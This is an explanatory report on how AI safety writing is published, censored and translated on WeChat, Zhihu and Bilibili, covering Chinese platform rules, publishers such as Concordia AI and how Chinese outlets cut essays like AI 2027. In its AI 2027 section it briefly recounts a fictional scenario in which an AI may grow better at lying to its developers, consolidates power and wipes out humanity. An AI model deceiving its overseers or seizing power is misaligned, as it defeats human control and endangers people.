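# AI safety writing on WeChat, Zhihu and Bilibili

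## The three platforms and the rules for publishing on them

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether people misuse them or the systems act in ways that nobody can stop or correct. Much of the writing on it appears first in English, so an author who wants researchers and officials in mainland China to read it generally needs a Chinese text on a Chinese platform. The three most important platforms are WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, where organisations and individuals also publish articles; Zhihu (知乎), a question-and-answer site; and Bilibili (哔哩哔哩), a video site. Some of the publishers are advocates, such as the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI (安远AI), and many are commercial technology media. The state regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), oversees all of these publishers' accounts and the content they post.

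### How a text finds its readers

Articles on WeChat are published through public accounts (公众号), which WeChat calls "Official Accounts" in English. People subscribe to accounts, get new articles in their feed, and forward the ones they like to friends. *The WeChat AI Field Guide*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, compares this to a Substack inside a messaging app. Discussion is more limited than that comparison suggests, because comments on WeChat articles are often restricted. Readers then have to look elsewhere for context or objections, and writers learn little from the page about how their articles were received. *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao and Shi-Kupfer, 2021) reports that WeChat had more than 1.2 billion monthly users in China in 2020 and around 8.5 million public accounts.

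For AI news, ChinaTalk recommends AI Era (新智元), which mixes repackaged Western technology stories with accessible accounts of new research and does little original reporting, and Synced (机器之心), which follows machine-learning papers more closely. 36Kr, which once ran a heavily cut translation of a ChinaTalk essay, is stronger on business. For policy, ChinaTalk recommends the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, and the in-house think tanks of Alibaba and Tencent. Safety essays appear in the same feed as posts from all of these sources and news of the week's model launches.

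On Zhihu, anyone can answer a posted question at length, and the thread stays public. The site puts the answer with the most replies or likes at the top, so a new answer in an old thread starts below those that are already popular. According to ChinaTalk, Zhihu has declined since the 2010s, when it was a home for liberal debate, but scholars and engineers can still be found there. ChinaTalk's story on the Chinese AI model Kimi relied heavily on Zhihu posts by engineers at Moonshot AI, the company that makes it.

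Bilibili viewers find videos through search, the site's recommendations or the uploaders they follow. Users also post other people's videos, including foreign talks and interviews with Chinese subtitles, so a lecture can gain a Chinese audience without the speaker knowing.

Material also moves between platforms. Mao and Shi-Kupfer begin with a 2020 case in which a journalism student at Tsinghua University interviewed two young researchers from the AI start-up Megvii about ethics and posted the video on Bilibili. A writer called Alter then discussed it in a WeChat article that many people read and reposted. Mao and Shi-Kupfer coded 395 opinion articles from WeChat and 372 answers from Zhihu, all published before 2021. Researchers in AI ethics and governance had written 47.1% of the WeChat articles, and media and industry accounts roughly 18% each. On Zhihu, members of the general public had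 written 65.3% of the answers. About two-thirds of the WeChat articles cited American or European sources, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was among the favourites. Zhihu users seldom cited foreign work and more often referred to science fiction. Specialists used WeChat to address an audience, while engineers and laypeople argued on Zhihu. That difference is still useful to know, but the percentages are a poor guide to 2026 because the sample predates ChatGPT and includes only what two Chinese search engines returned.

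### Which Western sites open in mainland China

The subtitled uploads matter because viewers in mainland China cannot reach YouTube without a VPN, software that routes traffic around the state's filters. GreatFire, a service that tests web addresses from inside the mainland, found a YouTube video blocked on 12 February 2026 and had recorded interference with the same link since March 2019. Access to the forum LessWrong, the paper repository arXiv and the newsletter host Substack is less well documented. Before linking Chinese readers to an original on one of those sites, an author should test the exact address, for example on GreatFire's site, and should include the main points in the Chinese text whatever the result.

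### Who may open an account

Individuals, enterprises, government bodies, media and other organisations can all register a WeChat public account, according to Sabio's *How to Open a WeChat Official Account*, a guide updated in July 2026 for AppInChina, a firm that sells help with registration. Mainland applicants can choose between a Subscription Account, meant for frequent publishing, and a Service Account, meant for dealing with customers. Applicants from outside the mainland can register only as an enterprise and only for a Service Account. Verification costs them 99 US dollars a year, compared with 300 yuan for a mainland entity. A foreign company can therefore publish only through an account meant for dealing with customers, and a foreign charity or university lab has no obvious way to register.

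Tencent has looser rules for Mini Programs, the small apps that run inside WeChat. Tencent's *Non-Chinese Mainland entity registration* allows foreign schools and associations to register them. The required documents include a registration certificate, a signed application, a scan of the contact person's identity document and three months of phone records. An outside agency then reviews these in 7 to 15 working days. WeChat also has an international account, but QPSoftware's *WeChat Service vs. Subscription*, another vendor's page, warns that only users outside China can see it.

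The usual workaround is a Chinese partner. AppInChina, for instance, offers to open an account under its own Chinese company. That company is then the registrant, and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Administrative Provisions on the Information Services Provided Through Official Accounts* (2021) forbid it to hand the account to anyone else without the platform's approval. These provisions are the main rulebook for everything that follows. They cover any account on a website or app that publishes text, pictures, audio or video to the public, including those of Zhihu columnists and Bilibili uploaders as well as WeChat official accounts.

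When an applicant registers an account, the platform must check their real identity against a mobile number, a resident identity card number or, for organisations, a unified social credit code (the state's registration number for legal entities). It must also compare the account's name, picture and description with the registrant. Anyone who wants to write on economics, education, medicine or law must show professional qualifications. The list of fields is open-ended but does not name AI.

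From 10 December 2026, WeChat will verify professional qualifications, job titles and honours more closely and limit how often accounts can change their names, according to 每日经济新闻's *微信：12月10日起将加强“自媒体”账号信息注册、修改的核验管理* (2026), which cites the platform's notice. Someone who signs as a professor or laboratory director should expect to have to prove it. The checks apply to self-media (自媒体), meaning accounts run by individuals or small firms that are not licensed news organisations.

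Chinese universities add their own approval rules. At Peking University, the heads of a unit's Party committee and administration must both sign the approval form for an official WeChat account (北京大学, 2018). The confidentiality office and the propaganda department must then agree, as must the university's research office if the unit is a research centre. Further rules put the Party's propaganda department in charge of overseeing content on all the university's official channels, including Twitter and Facebook (北京大学, 2019). Both documents are some years old and come from one university, but they suggest why a lab might prefer to have an outside publisher post its safety work, since a personal or commercial account needs none of these signatures.

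### What an account may publish

An account needs a state licence to collect, edit or publish news for the public. A technical essay on how to test a model for deception is clearly not news. Commentary on a new export control or a government's AI policy comes much closer, so self-media accounts have good reason to stick to technical topics.

The same provisions require an account to stay within the subject category it registered and to review its own content at every stage, from the choice of topic to the comments. Accounts that reproduce other people's work must name the copyright owner and any traceable source, a duty that directly affects translation. The CAC tightened this duty in July 2023 by making platforms responsible for ensuring that self-media accounts identify their sources on current affairs and public policy, according to Caixin's *China Strengthens Rules for ‘Self’ Media* (2023).

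The regulator enforced this rule literally in 2026. 新华网's *网信部门严管“自媒体”未规范标注信息来源行为* (2026), a CAC notice on the website of the state news agency Xinhua, announced action against 3,704 accounts over missing or vague sources on current affairs. It condemned wordings such as 外媒消息 ("foreign media reports"). One account it named, on Bilibili, had posted footage of international events with lurid titles and no source. A translator who gives the author, outlet and date of a Western essay is much safer than one who writes that "foreign experts warn".

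Video is also subject to the *网络音视频信息服务管理规定* (2019) of the CAC (国家互联网信息办公室). These rules make the culture ministry and the broadcasting administration joint supervisors of online audio and video with the CAC, and they apply to users as well as to the companies that run the services.

Since 1 September 2025, anyone who publishes AI-generated content through an online platform must also declare it and label it with the function that the platform provides. This duty comes from Article 10 of 国家互联网信息办公室's *人工智能生成合成内容标识办法*, the labelling measures. The measures define AI-generated content as text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes generated or synthesised with AI. Labels can be visible to the reader or hidden in the file's data. In a text, a visible label can appear at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in the middle. According to the summary in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling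 of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), platforms and the companies that provide AI tools must verify, disclose and preserve the labels.

Regulators punish accounts that omit the label. TechNode (2026) reported in February that a campaign against unlabelled AI content had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items. Most of the examples were fabrications and impersonations, which are very different from an essay on alignment. But the definition makes no exception for translation, and on a plain reading it covers an essay that a language model has translated into Chinese. Declaring such a text takes the publisher little effort. The definition leaves open how much human editing would remove the duty to declare it.

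The rules may change further. In July 2026 the 国家互联网信息办公室 (2026) published a second draft revision of the general measures on internet information services, with comments due by 2 August. The draft is not yet binding.

### How a post disappears

Removal usually begins with automated screening. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, describes software that scans text, pictures and video in real time and blocks or flags what looks sensitive, while human reviewers decide the ambiguous cases. The software can filter content before anyone reads it. Law, an exiled Hong Kong democracy activist, cites a WeChat user whose joke about Xi Jinping and immortality disappeared from the user's phone and never reached the intended colleague. Because that was a private message about the country's leader, it is weak evidence of how the filters treat an article on AI risk.

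The Cyberspace Administration of China gives platforms a graduated set of sanctions for violations. A platform can warn the account, restrict its functions, suspend new posts, stop its advertising, close it, and finally blacklist the owner and bar re-registration. It must keep a record, report the case to the regulator, offer a visible channel for appeals and publish a time limit for handling them. The platform therefore both polices content and makes the first ruling on violations. Under the revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, a platform that fails to remove banned content faces a fine of 2 to 10 million yuan if the consequences are especially serious, according to 李, 冀 and 范 (2025); the previous maximum was 1 million. The authorities can also shut the site or revoke its licence.

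The provisions prohibit false information, fake sources, unlicensed news and stirring up extreme emotions, among other things, but they do not list AI safety. The risk for a safety essay comes from the material around its argument, such as a passage on Chinese surveillance or a comparison of political systems. A platform facing a fine of that size has little reason to defend a borderline paragraph, so an editor who knows this has good reason to self-censor by cutting the paragraph before anyone orders it.

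### One word for safety and security

Even an article that passes every check has an ambiguous subject heading, because the Chinese word anquan (安全) means both "safety" and "security". The same word appears in the Chinese terms for AI safety, cybersecurity and national security.

In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee that sets the country's domestic goals roughly every five years, called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) points out that the official English version has "safety" where translations of some earlier documents had "security". The Chinese term is equally broad under either translation, and the same decision placed AI beside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters as a matter of national security and public safety. The English wording is therefore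 decent evidence that officials wanted foreign readers to read "safety", but weaker evidence of a change in policy or of what the systems will oversee.

Two 2024 documents from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, show how many kinds of risk the word anquan (安全) can cover. One, on anquan assessments for generative AI, deals mainly with content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and commercial violations. The other, a governance framework, covers biological and cyber misuse and loss of control (失控), the risk that an AI system acts in ways its developers and users can no longer stop or correct. A WeChat headline containing AI安全 could refer to either set of risks. Writers who mean loss of control will be clearer if they use that term in the title. Anyone who counts Chinese articles on "AI safety" by searching for anquan will include many about chatbots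 that gave politically unwelcome answers.

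## Who publishes AI safety material in Chinese

Two commercial outlets, AI Era and Synced, each have millions of followers, according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*. They cover safety when it is in the news. Other publishers work on the subject all year, including Concordia AI, several university and state-backed institutes, and the people who translate Western books and newsletters into Chinese. The size of these publishers' audiences is much harder to establish.

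### Concordia AI's work inside China

In *Chinese AI*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, recalled starting out in AI at Tsinghua University, studying its governance in Britain, and consulting for OpenAI around 2019 on how to release early language models such as GPT-2. Tse then helped the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), a leading research lab, with a set of ethics principles, and founded Concordia around that time.

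By 2022 Concordia was teaching alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. That August, jskatt, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked in *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?* whether Mandarin speakers had anything like the introductory courses available in English. A Concordia research analyst replied that the organisation had just finished the first lecture series on alignment in China. The speakers were Rohin Shah, Paul Christiano, David Krueger, Jacob Steinhardt, Max Tegmark and Brian Christian, most of them researchers in the field. The analyst added that Concordia had translated "a bunch of AI alignment works" into Chinese to market the lectures, but did not name the works or give attendance figures.

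On 10 June 2023, Concordia AI co-hosted and moderated a full-day forum at BAAI's conference titled AI安全与对齐 ("AI Safety and Alignment"). Because 安全 (anquan) is ambiguous, adding 对齐 (alignment) showed Chinese readers that the forum was not about cybersecurity or banned content. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1*, the speakers included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, Tsinghua and Peking University. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for Chinese researchers to contribute to alignment. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, explained why superintelligence might arrive sooner than he had expected. BAAI's dean, Huang Tiejun, argued that the discussion should stay open because people know too little about how to build safe AI.

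Concordia then moved to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, a larger and more official event. A deputy secretary-general of the city government opened its forum there in July 2024. Concordia AI (2024) lists talks by Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, and by the heads of several Chinese labs. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who leads a Tsinghua institute, proposed that developers spend 10% of their AI research effort on safety. On one panel, researchers from Peking University, Shanghai AI Lab, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Berkeley agreed that existing alignment techniques cannot ensure that models are safe. These were strong statements for Chinese scientists to make to a Chinese audience. Concordia certainly reached the Chinese audience who attended, but its English summary links to a playlist on YouTube, which is blocked in the mainland,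 so the recordings there mainly serve foreigners.

Concordia AI held further forums at the conference in 2025 and 2026. The 2026 forum covered frontier and agentic AI, and its speakers included Bengio, Shanghai AI Lab's director Zhou Bowen, and Xue Lan, who heads an AI governance institute at Tsinghua. Concordia also launched the second version of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform there, which tests models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The platform's quarterly report in May 2026 had found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. By August, the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

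Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that Concordia does three kinds of work. It advises government bodies and sits on national standards committees, helps AI companies with their safety practices, and convenes experts and explains Asian developments to foreigners. Concordia also wrote a framework with Shanghai AI Lab for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. Tse did not include popular writing for Chinese readers in the list, which may explain why a search found no follower, view or article counts for Concordia on WeChat, Zhihu or Bilibili.

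ChinaTalk's guide to AI public accounts recommends more than a dozen sources, but not Concordia or any university lab. The guide collects contributors' favourite sources for following AI news, so an omission is weak evidence of how many people subscribe. But it suggests that someone who follows Chinese AI through the usual WeChat accounts could easily miss Concordia, the country's best-known safety organisation.

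### Concordia's work in English

Much of what Concordia publishes presents Chinese thinking on AI to English readers. It launched its newsletter, AI Safety in China, in 2023 and planned to publish it about every two weeks. The first issue reported that Robin Li of Baidu had warned of losing control of advanced AI. Concordia believed this was the first public reference to the danger by the head of a major Chinese technology company. The issue also introduced Chinese Perspectives on AI, a website where Concordia publishes English translations of leading Chinese thinkers on AI risk. Concordia also led the translation of a draft AI law by Chinese scholars for DigiChina, a project at Stanford University.

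Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) fell behind the newsletter's fortnightly schedule, coming out in April 2025 because staff had been busy with the AI summit in France and other research. By April 2026, a copy of that issue showed "Over 1,000 subscribers", all reading in English. This is the only audience figure for Concordia that is easy to find. In September and October 2026, the newsletter was again appearing about twice a month.

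The long reports have a similar purpose. The first *State of AI Safety in China*, about 160 pages long, came out in October 2023 under the organisation's older name, Concordia Consulting. Its executive summary, copied into the forum post *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), describes international understanding of Chinese thinking on the subject as limited, and the report aims to close that gap. Later editions followed, and the 2026 one has an interactive website.

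This work helps Western authors who want Chinese readers find Chinese scientists who have already made a similar argument. These scientists are easy to overlook from abroad. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* draws mostly on Chinese sources on local platforms, many of them speeches given to entirely Chinese audiences and never promoted in English. Citing one of these speeches gives Chinese readers a familiar name to start from.

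### University and state-backed labs

The Alignment and Interaction Research Lab (PAIR Lab) at Peking University does technical work on alignment and teaches the subject. In 2023 it released OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning with user guides that novices can follow. It also released Beaver, a library for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it. The lab's version of this method adds constraints meant to keep the answers safe. In the lab's own tests, the resulting model beat Alpaca, an earlier open model, on safety measures. Concordia AI called the lab's explicit focus on alignment encouraging but thought it unclear how promising the method was.

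The group has also produced a tutorial site and a Chinese version of its survey of alignment research. The survey is probably more useful to a student than a translated essay, because it covers the competing methods and gives the Chinese terms for them. It also comes from a Chinese lab, so nobody has to present it as foreign opinion.

Research groups like this one have multiplied. Concordia AI counts a group as key if at least one of its researchers has been the anchor author of three or more papers on frontier safety. It found 11 such groups in May 2024 and 24 in December, mostly in universities. In 2025 Tse put the number of groups with several safety papers at about 31. This growth does not necessarily mean more material in Chinese, because Chinese AI researchers generally publish their methods in English at international conferences.

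Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, in Shanghai, is one university centre that writes for WeChat. In February 2026 two of its research assistants published *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026), which presents the new edition of a report by more than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations. Liu and Yuan asked, among other things, whether the world had become safer since the previous edition. The centre's English page links to the WeChat original. Writers of explainers like this select what they think a Chinese reader needs from a long foreign document, rather than translating it or presenting original research, and they publish within weeks.

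The most visible state-backed publisher is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's research institute. Its account posts summaries of its own reports and official write-ups of conferences. ChinaTalk finds these less exciting than the commercial feeds but useful for seeing what technocrats in Beijing are watching. CAICT also has a separate account for AI governance, which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding introduced to English readers in the ChinAI newsletter issue *CAICT’s new AI Governance WeChat Public Account*.

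CAICT uses anquan in its broadest sense. In April 2024 it announced on WeChat the first results of its AI Safety Benchmark, which tests models mainly on research ethics, data security and the content of their answers. A few questions test whether a model shows hostility to humanity. Concordia AI found that four of CAICT's longer reports from late 2024 discuss loss of control and chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. CAICT's publications therefore cover extreme risks, but alongside compliance matters and in the style of a government ministry.

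There is much less evidence that Tsinghua or Shanghai AI Lab run regular safety channels on WeChat or Bilibili, or that PAIR Lab has a public account. Their researchers speak at Concordia's forums and write papers. It is unclear whether Peking University's approval rules have deterred PAIR Lab from opening an account.

### Books and newsletters in translation

Some of the earliest AI safety material in Chinese was translated books. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, which argues that machines should remain uncertain about what people want, appeared as AI新生. Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, on threats to humanity's survival, appeared as 危崖. The forum account gpcn, writing for people whose careers combine China with global priorities, reports that this group's growth helped support both translations.

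Huang Tiejun and BAAI's chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, endorsed the Chinese translation of *Human Compatible* in 2021, and Zhang discussed the book with Russell at a prominent Chinese AI conference. In the same year, Huang and Gao Wen, both advisers on national AI policy, wrote with colleagues about the risks of artificial general intelligence. They drew their summary of possible remedies from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Senior Chinese scientists had therefore already circulated the central ideas when Concordia's lectures began.

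Translators also worked on the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah's digest of new research. In the 2022 discussion that jskatt started, one participant noticed that the Chinese versions were now being posted directly on the newsletter's English website, and another replied that the two were in sync. This is convenient for Chinese researchers who already follow the newsletter, but people who read only WeChat won't see a translation until somebody posts it there.

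### The dispute over translating at all

Some of the people most interested in reaching China advised against rushing into translation. Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. His *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (2018), written after a year of research on China, argued that most translation should wait, and that Chinese was among the languages for which it should wait longest.

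Todd worried mainly about "lock in". Many people in Britain and America still thought that 80,000 Hours mainly advised them to earn money and give it away, years after the organisation had begun to correct this. A bad first impression in China would be just as hard to change, and might also attract the censors.

Language made such an impression likely. The first Chinese name for effective altruism, 有效利他主义, implied great self-sacrifice, sounded foreign and resembled the name of a political ideology. One candidate for "existential risk", 生存危机, differed by one character from the title of a computer game. The English texts were also out of date, and mass media would strip out any nuance the translator had kept.

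Todd proposed starting with conversations among a few people with relevant expertise. Once there were about 100 committed people, they could test written materials on each other and later publish them, with books and podcasts before short articles. In support, Todd cited a survey in which personal referral was the most common route into the movement. This result is suggestive, but the people surveyed had plenty of English texts to read once a friend had referred them.

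David Moss replied to Todd that most of this was an argument against mass publicity. A small discussion group also needs something to read, and a faithful translation may distort the ideas less than a text that local members write from scratch. Todd answered that in practice translators tend to publish widely at once.

A member of the movement's German-speaking branch agreed with Todd, saying that the press there kept returning to charitable donations and Peter Singer's views on infanticide, while the more advanced material remained in English. But an organiser from the Czech Republic thought delay also did harm, because capable volunteers lose interest and find other things to do. A Chinese national living in the West broadly supported Todd but wanted a small set of professionally translated texts. The same person, citing the experience of missionary friends ten years earlier, warned that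 the Chinese government watches recruitment by foreign social movements. If that is still true, private meetings may carry more risk than a published article.

Todd later became more favourable to expansion, while still preferring to build a capable native-language team first and then invest heavily in it.

When a Chinese edition of *Human Compatible* came up for discussion in 2020, one commenter thought the argument also applied to AI safety, because the subject is just as specialised and easy to garble. The opposite argument appears in the thread by jskatt. Readers can understand why advanced AI might be dangerous without accepting a theory of how to live or give, so alignment texts may carry less risk than the movement's general literature. They also lead an interested engineer to useful work in fewer steps.

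Concordia's record fits parts of both positions. It has a team in Beijing, works closely with a limited number of experts, and used its early translations to support lectures, much as Todd advised. But it also invited famous speakers and formed partnerships with prestigious institutions, which Todd had listed among the things beginners overvalue. The distinction may not have mattered much in this case, because partnering with BAAI, a prestigious lab, was also a way to work with the right expert. Its dean, Huang Tiejun, was one of the few Chinese scientists who had already written about the problem.

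The claim of lower risk also looks sound so far. Concordia describes itself as an organisation for AI safety and governance, so it doesn't need a Chinese name for effective altruism. It has discussed loss of control at official events for several years, and state bodies now use the term too. But one successful organisation is weak evidence, because projects that failed or never started leave little trace.

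Todd's point about first impressions applies differently to AI safety because the word anquan already had its official meanings before any advocate translated an alignment paper. Translators could not choose a term for "safety" that was free of those meanings, but they could choose the words around it, as Concordia did when it put 对齐 ("alignment") in the title of its forum.

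## How Western essays are translated, cut and discussed

Western essays on AI risk often reach Chinese readers without anyone planning it. Commercial outlets such as AI Era and Synced cover them as technology news, sometimes within a day, and decide for themselves what to keep. Two studies have examined how these outlets handled the essays and how their readers responded.

The earlier one, *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* (2025), is a post on the forum LessWrong by the users jeanne_ and eeeee. It covers the reception of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025. In the scenario, an American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own AI research while racing a Chinese company, DeepCent. Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models. In one of the two endings, AI wipes out humanity. jeanne_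 and eeeee searched news sites, video platforms, forums and blogs, and analysed nine Chinese items from the first few days after the scenario's release.

Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, wrote the later study, which AI Frontiers published in May 2026. During a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Duff collected 61 mainland sources on *AI 2027* and three other essays. "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner, calls for an AI Manhattan Project to keep America ahead. "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states may deter each other from building superintelligence. "The Adolescence of Technology", by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes the main risks of powerful AI and possible defences. Duff regards competition between the United States and China as a central theme of all four.

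| Essay | Chinese sources | Estimated readership | Share mentioning US-China competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" | 13 | Hundreds of thousands | Not given |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" | 6 | Hundreds of thousands | Not given |
| *AI 2027* | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 60% |
| "The Adolescence of Technology" | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 18% |
| All four | 61 | Not given | 43% |

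### How many people read the coverage

A readership of over a million is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, in which jeanne_ and eeeee found low engagement "across the board". They recorded 105 views for a Bilibili video that walked through *AI 2027*, 844 for a subtitled interview with two of its authors, and 24 for a post on the developer site Juejin. A blog post on Tencent News had one like and one comment. The only full Chinese translation they found, attributed to Google's Gemini 2.5 model, had 105 views.

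Most of the gap comes from differences in what each study could count. The small numbers are for hobbyists' posts in their first weeks. jeanne_ and eeeee had no readership figure for the AI Era article, which ran on WeChat and two large news sites and was probably among the most widely read of the nine. Their sample also contained one large exception, a Zhihu thread with 155,480 views.

Duff's count included another year of coverage. Most of the 61 sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six had more. Zhihu threads on *AI 2027* had nearly 200,000 views by then, consistent with the earlier count, and threads on Amodei's essay had nearly 280,000. Interest can also return long after publication, as it did when "Situational Awareness" got a second wave of coverage about a year later, when the returns of Aschenbrenner's hedge fund made news.

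The estimate of a million views for *AI 2027* is plausible. If Zhihu supplied 200,000 of them, the other twenty or so sources would need to average about 40,000 each, well within the range Duff reports. The estimate counts views rather than people, so someone who read AI Era's article and then opened the Zhihu thread would count twice.

### What Zhihu users objected to

The Zhihu thread on the predictions in *AI 2027* had at least 36 answers, and the site had accepted it as a trending post by 7 April. According to jeanne_ and eeeee, many commenters objected to China's role as the antagonist. One called the report "full of anti-China sentiments" and asked why former OpenAI staff hated China when, by this user's figure, Chinese immigrants made up 28% of the company. Others dismissed the scenario as "semi-science fiction" and suspected that its authors wanted to influence American policy. Some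 replied with nationalism of their own, including calls to "reunite with Taiwan".

Some users also raised technical objections. One placed the forecast within an "AGI [artificial general intelligence] Manhattan Consensus" around OpenAI, doubted its assumptions about how hard alignment is, and warned against developing AGI behind closed doors. Another thought geopolitical instability could disrupt the timeline. But a third user took the forecast more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had come true.

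A commenter on the LessWrong post objected to the theft in the plot. The commenter argued that more people believe China can innovate since the success of the AI company DeepSeek and of Chinese electric cars, so the theft sounds like "China bad" noise and distracts from the wider argument. The commenter thought a scenario in which Chinese labs competed with good models of their own would have worked better. This is one reader's opinion, but it matches the complaints on Zhihu.

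The 61 sources in the later study were much calmer in tone. Duff classed 85% as neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay's content, and described the general pattern as serious and sympathetic. Some coverage was friendly. AI Era called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although he is a prominent supporter of chip export controls against China. But an outlet that summarises an essay without taking a position hasn't endorsed it. AI Era ended its article on *AI 2027* with the views of critics who found the scenario unscientific and unrealistic.

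The Zhihu users also seem to have read the English original, including the parts about China, since AI Era's version contains much less that would have angered them.

### AI Era's timeline, line by line

AI Era published its article on WeChat less than a day after *AI 2027* came out. It then appeared on the financial portal Sina Finance and on The Paper (澎湃新闻), a state media outlet. The article opens with a timeline, which jeanne_ and eeeee translated. Up to April 2027, it compares with the section headings of *AI 2027* as follows. (FLOP are floating-point operations, a measure of computing work.)

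| Date | Section of *AI 2027* | AI Era's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Mid 2025 | Stumbling Agents | None |
| Late 2025 | The World's Most Expensive AI | Most expensive AI is born; computing power reaches 10^27 FLOP |
| Early 2026 | Coding Automation | Programming becomes automated |
| Mid 2026 | China Wakes Up | None |
| Late 2026 | AI Takes Some Jobs | AI replaces some jobs |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 Never Finishes Learning | None |
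| February 2027 | China Steals Agent-2 | None |
| March 2027 | Algorithmic Breakthroughs | Algorithmic breakthrough; Agent-2 is born |
| April 2027 | Alignment for Agent-3 | None |

AI Era's remaining entries begin with self-improving AI in June and end in December, when a system called Agent-5 is consolidating power and people have only months left to control their future.

Both sections with China in the title are missing, but so are three others. Keeping four of the nine sections at random would drop both about 28% of the time, so the headings alone are weak evidence of a political cut. A better test is to compare the Tencent News post by the blogger Liu Pangpang (柳胖胖), whose timeline is about as short. Liu kept the mid-2026 entry, "China fully awakens", and joked that China had already woken up ahead of schedule. So a timeline of that length had room for the entry, and a large portal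 published it. Liu did leave out the theft and the rivalry between the two companies.

The cuts also weaken the safety argument. In the original, China's leaders pool the country's AI research in mid-2026 and order the theft of Agent-2 in February 2027, which heightens the sense of an arms race. Without the race, readers see the AI becoming dangerous but miss a main reason its developers don't slow down. AI Era's timeline also skips the April 2027 section, which describes the alignment problem and contains nothing specific to China. In that section, OpenBrain's researchers can't tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or just better at lying.

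There is also a mistake about the March breakthroughs, which produce Agent-3 in the original. Agent-2 was already in training in January. AI Era's headline gives the report's length as 76 pages instead of 71, and several other Chinese items repeated the wrong number, which helps to trace how the coverage spread. One of them, on the blog Yumiok, listed similar milestones and also left out China. It probably copied AI Era or a shared source, in which case leaving out China was not a separate decision.

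### Cuts in longer translations

The subtitled video on Bilibili shows the first 46 minutes of an interview of about three hours that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel did with Kokotajlo and Alexander. This part covers the scenario, the forecasts for 2025 and 2026, why language models weren't making discoveries, and the prospect of an intelligence explosion. The sections "Race with China" and "Misalignment" come later, and jeanne_ and eeeee checked and found that the account had not posted them separately. They suspect the uploader was censoring concerns about control and global power.

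It seems doubtful that the uploader cut the talk for political reasons. Everything after a certain point is missing, including a harmless section on whether superintelligence could transform science. A political editor could have skipped the section on China and carried on. The uploader may have stopped because subtitling three hours of talk is a lot of work. Political editing is more likely in the other Bilibili video. Its maker conveyed most of the early scenes involving China accurately but skipped the protests against the Chinese state in one of the endings. Even there the evidence is mixed, because the video left out the other ending and told viewers to look it up.

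The clearest case is a translation of Amodei's essay by the financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻, "Wall Street News"). Duff reports that it omits only the paragraph singling out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat, but more is missing, at least from the English version, *Human civilization faces the most severe test!* (2026), on the investment app LongPort. LongPort may have introduced some of the differences, but the main cuts follow a pattern.

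Amodei lists four ways in which AI could strengthen autocracies: autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice. The translation omits the item on surveillance, which mentions the Party, and the lines about TikTok under propaganda. Amodei then ranks the actors to worry about "in order of severity" and puts the Party first. The translation keeps that phrase but starts the list with democracies, so a Chinese reader would reasonably conclude that Amodei fears democratic governments most. The translation also cuts his demand to stop selling chips and data centres to the Party, but keeps his attack on the arguments for "this sale".

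A careful reader could notice the gaps, because the item on strategic advice refers back to three strategies when only two remain, and a later passage discusses surveillance as an item in the list. Wallstreetcn kept other sensitive material, including the statement that China is years behind in making advanced chips, two references to defending Taiwan, and a call to weaken authoritarian regimes from within. Whoever made the cuts seems to have looked for accusations against the Party rather than for everything that might offend a censor.

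Other publishers changed the wording. A headhunting firm's translation of Amodei replaced "CCP" with "large state entities", according to Duff. The outlet 硅星GenAI wrote about "misuse for seizing power" in general terms, without mentioning the Chinese government. That phrase is Amodei's own section heading, so the summary was accurate, though incomplete.

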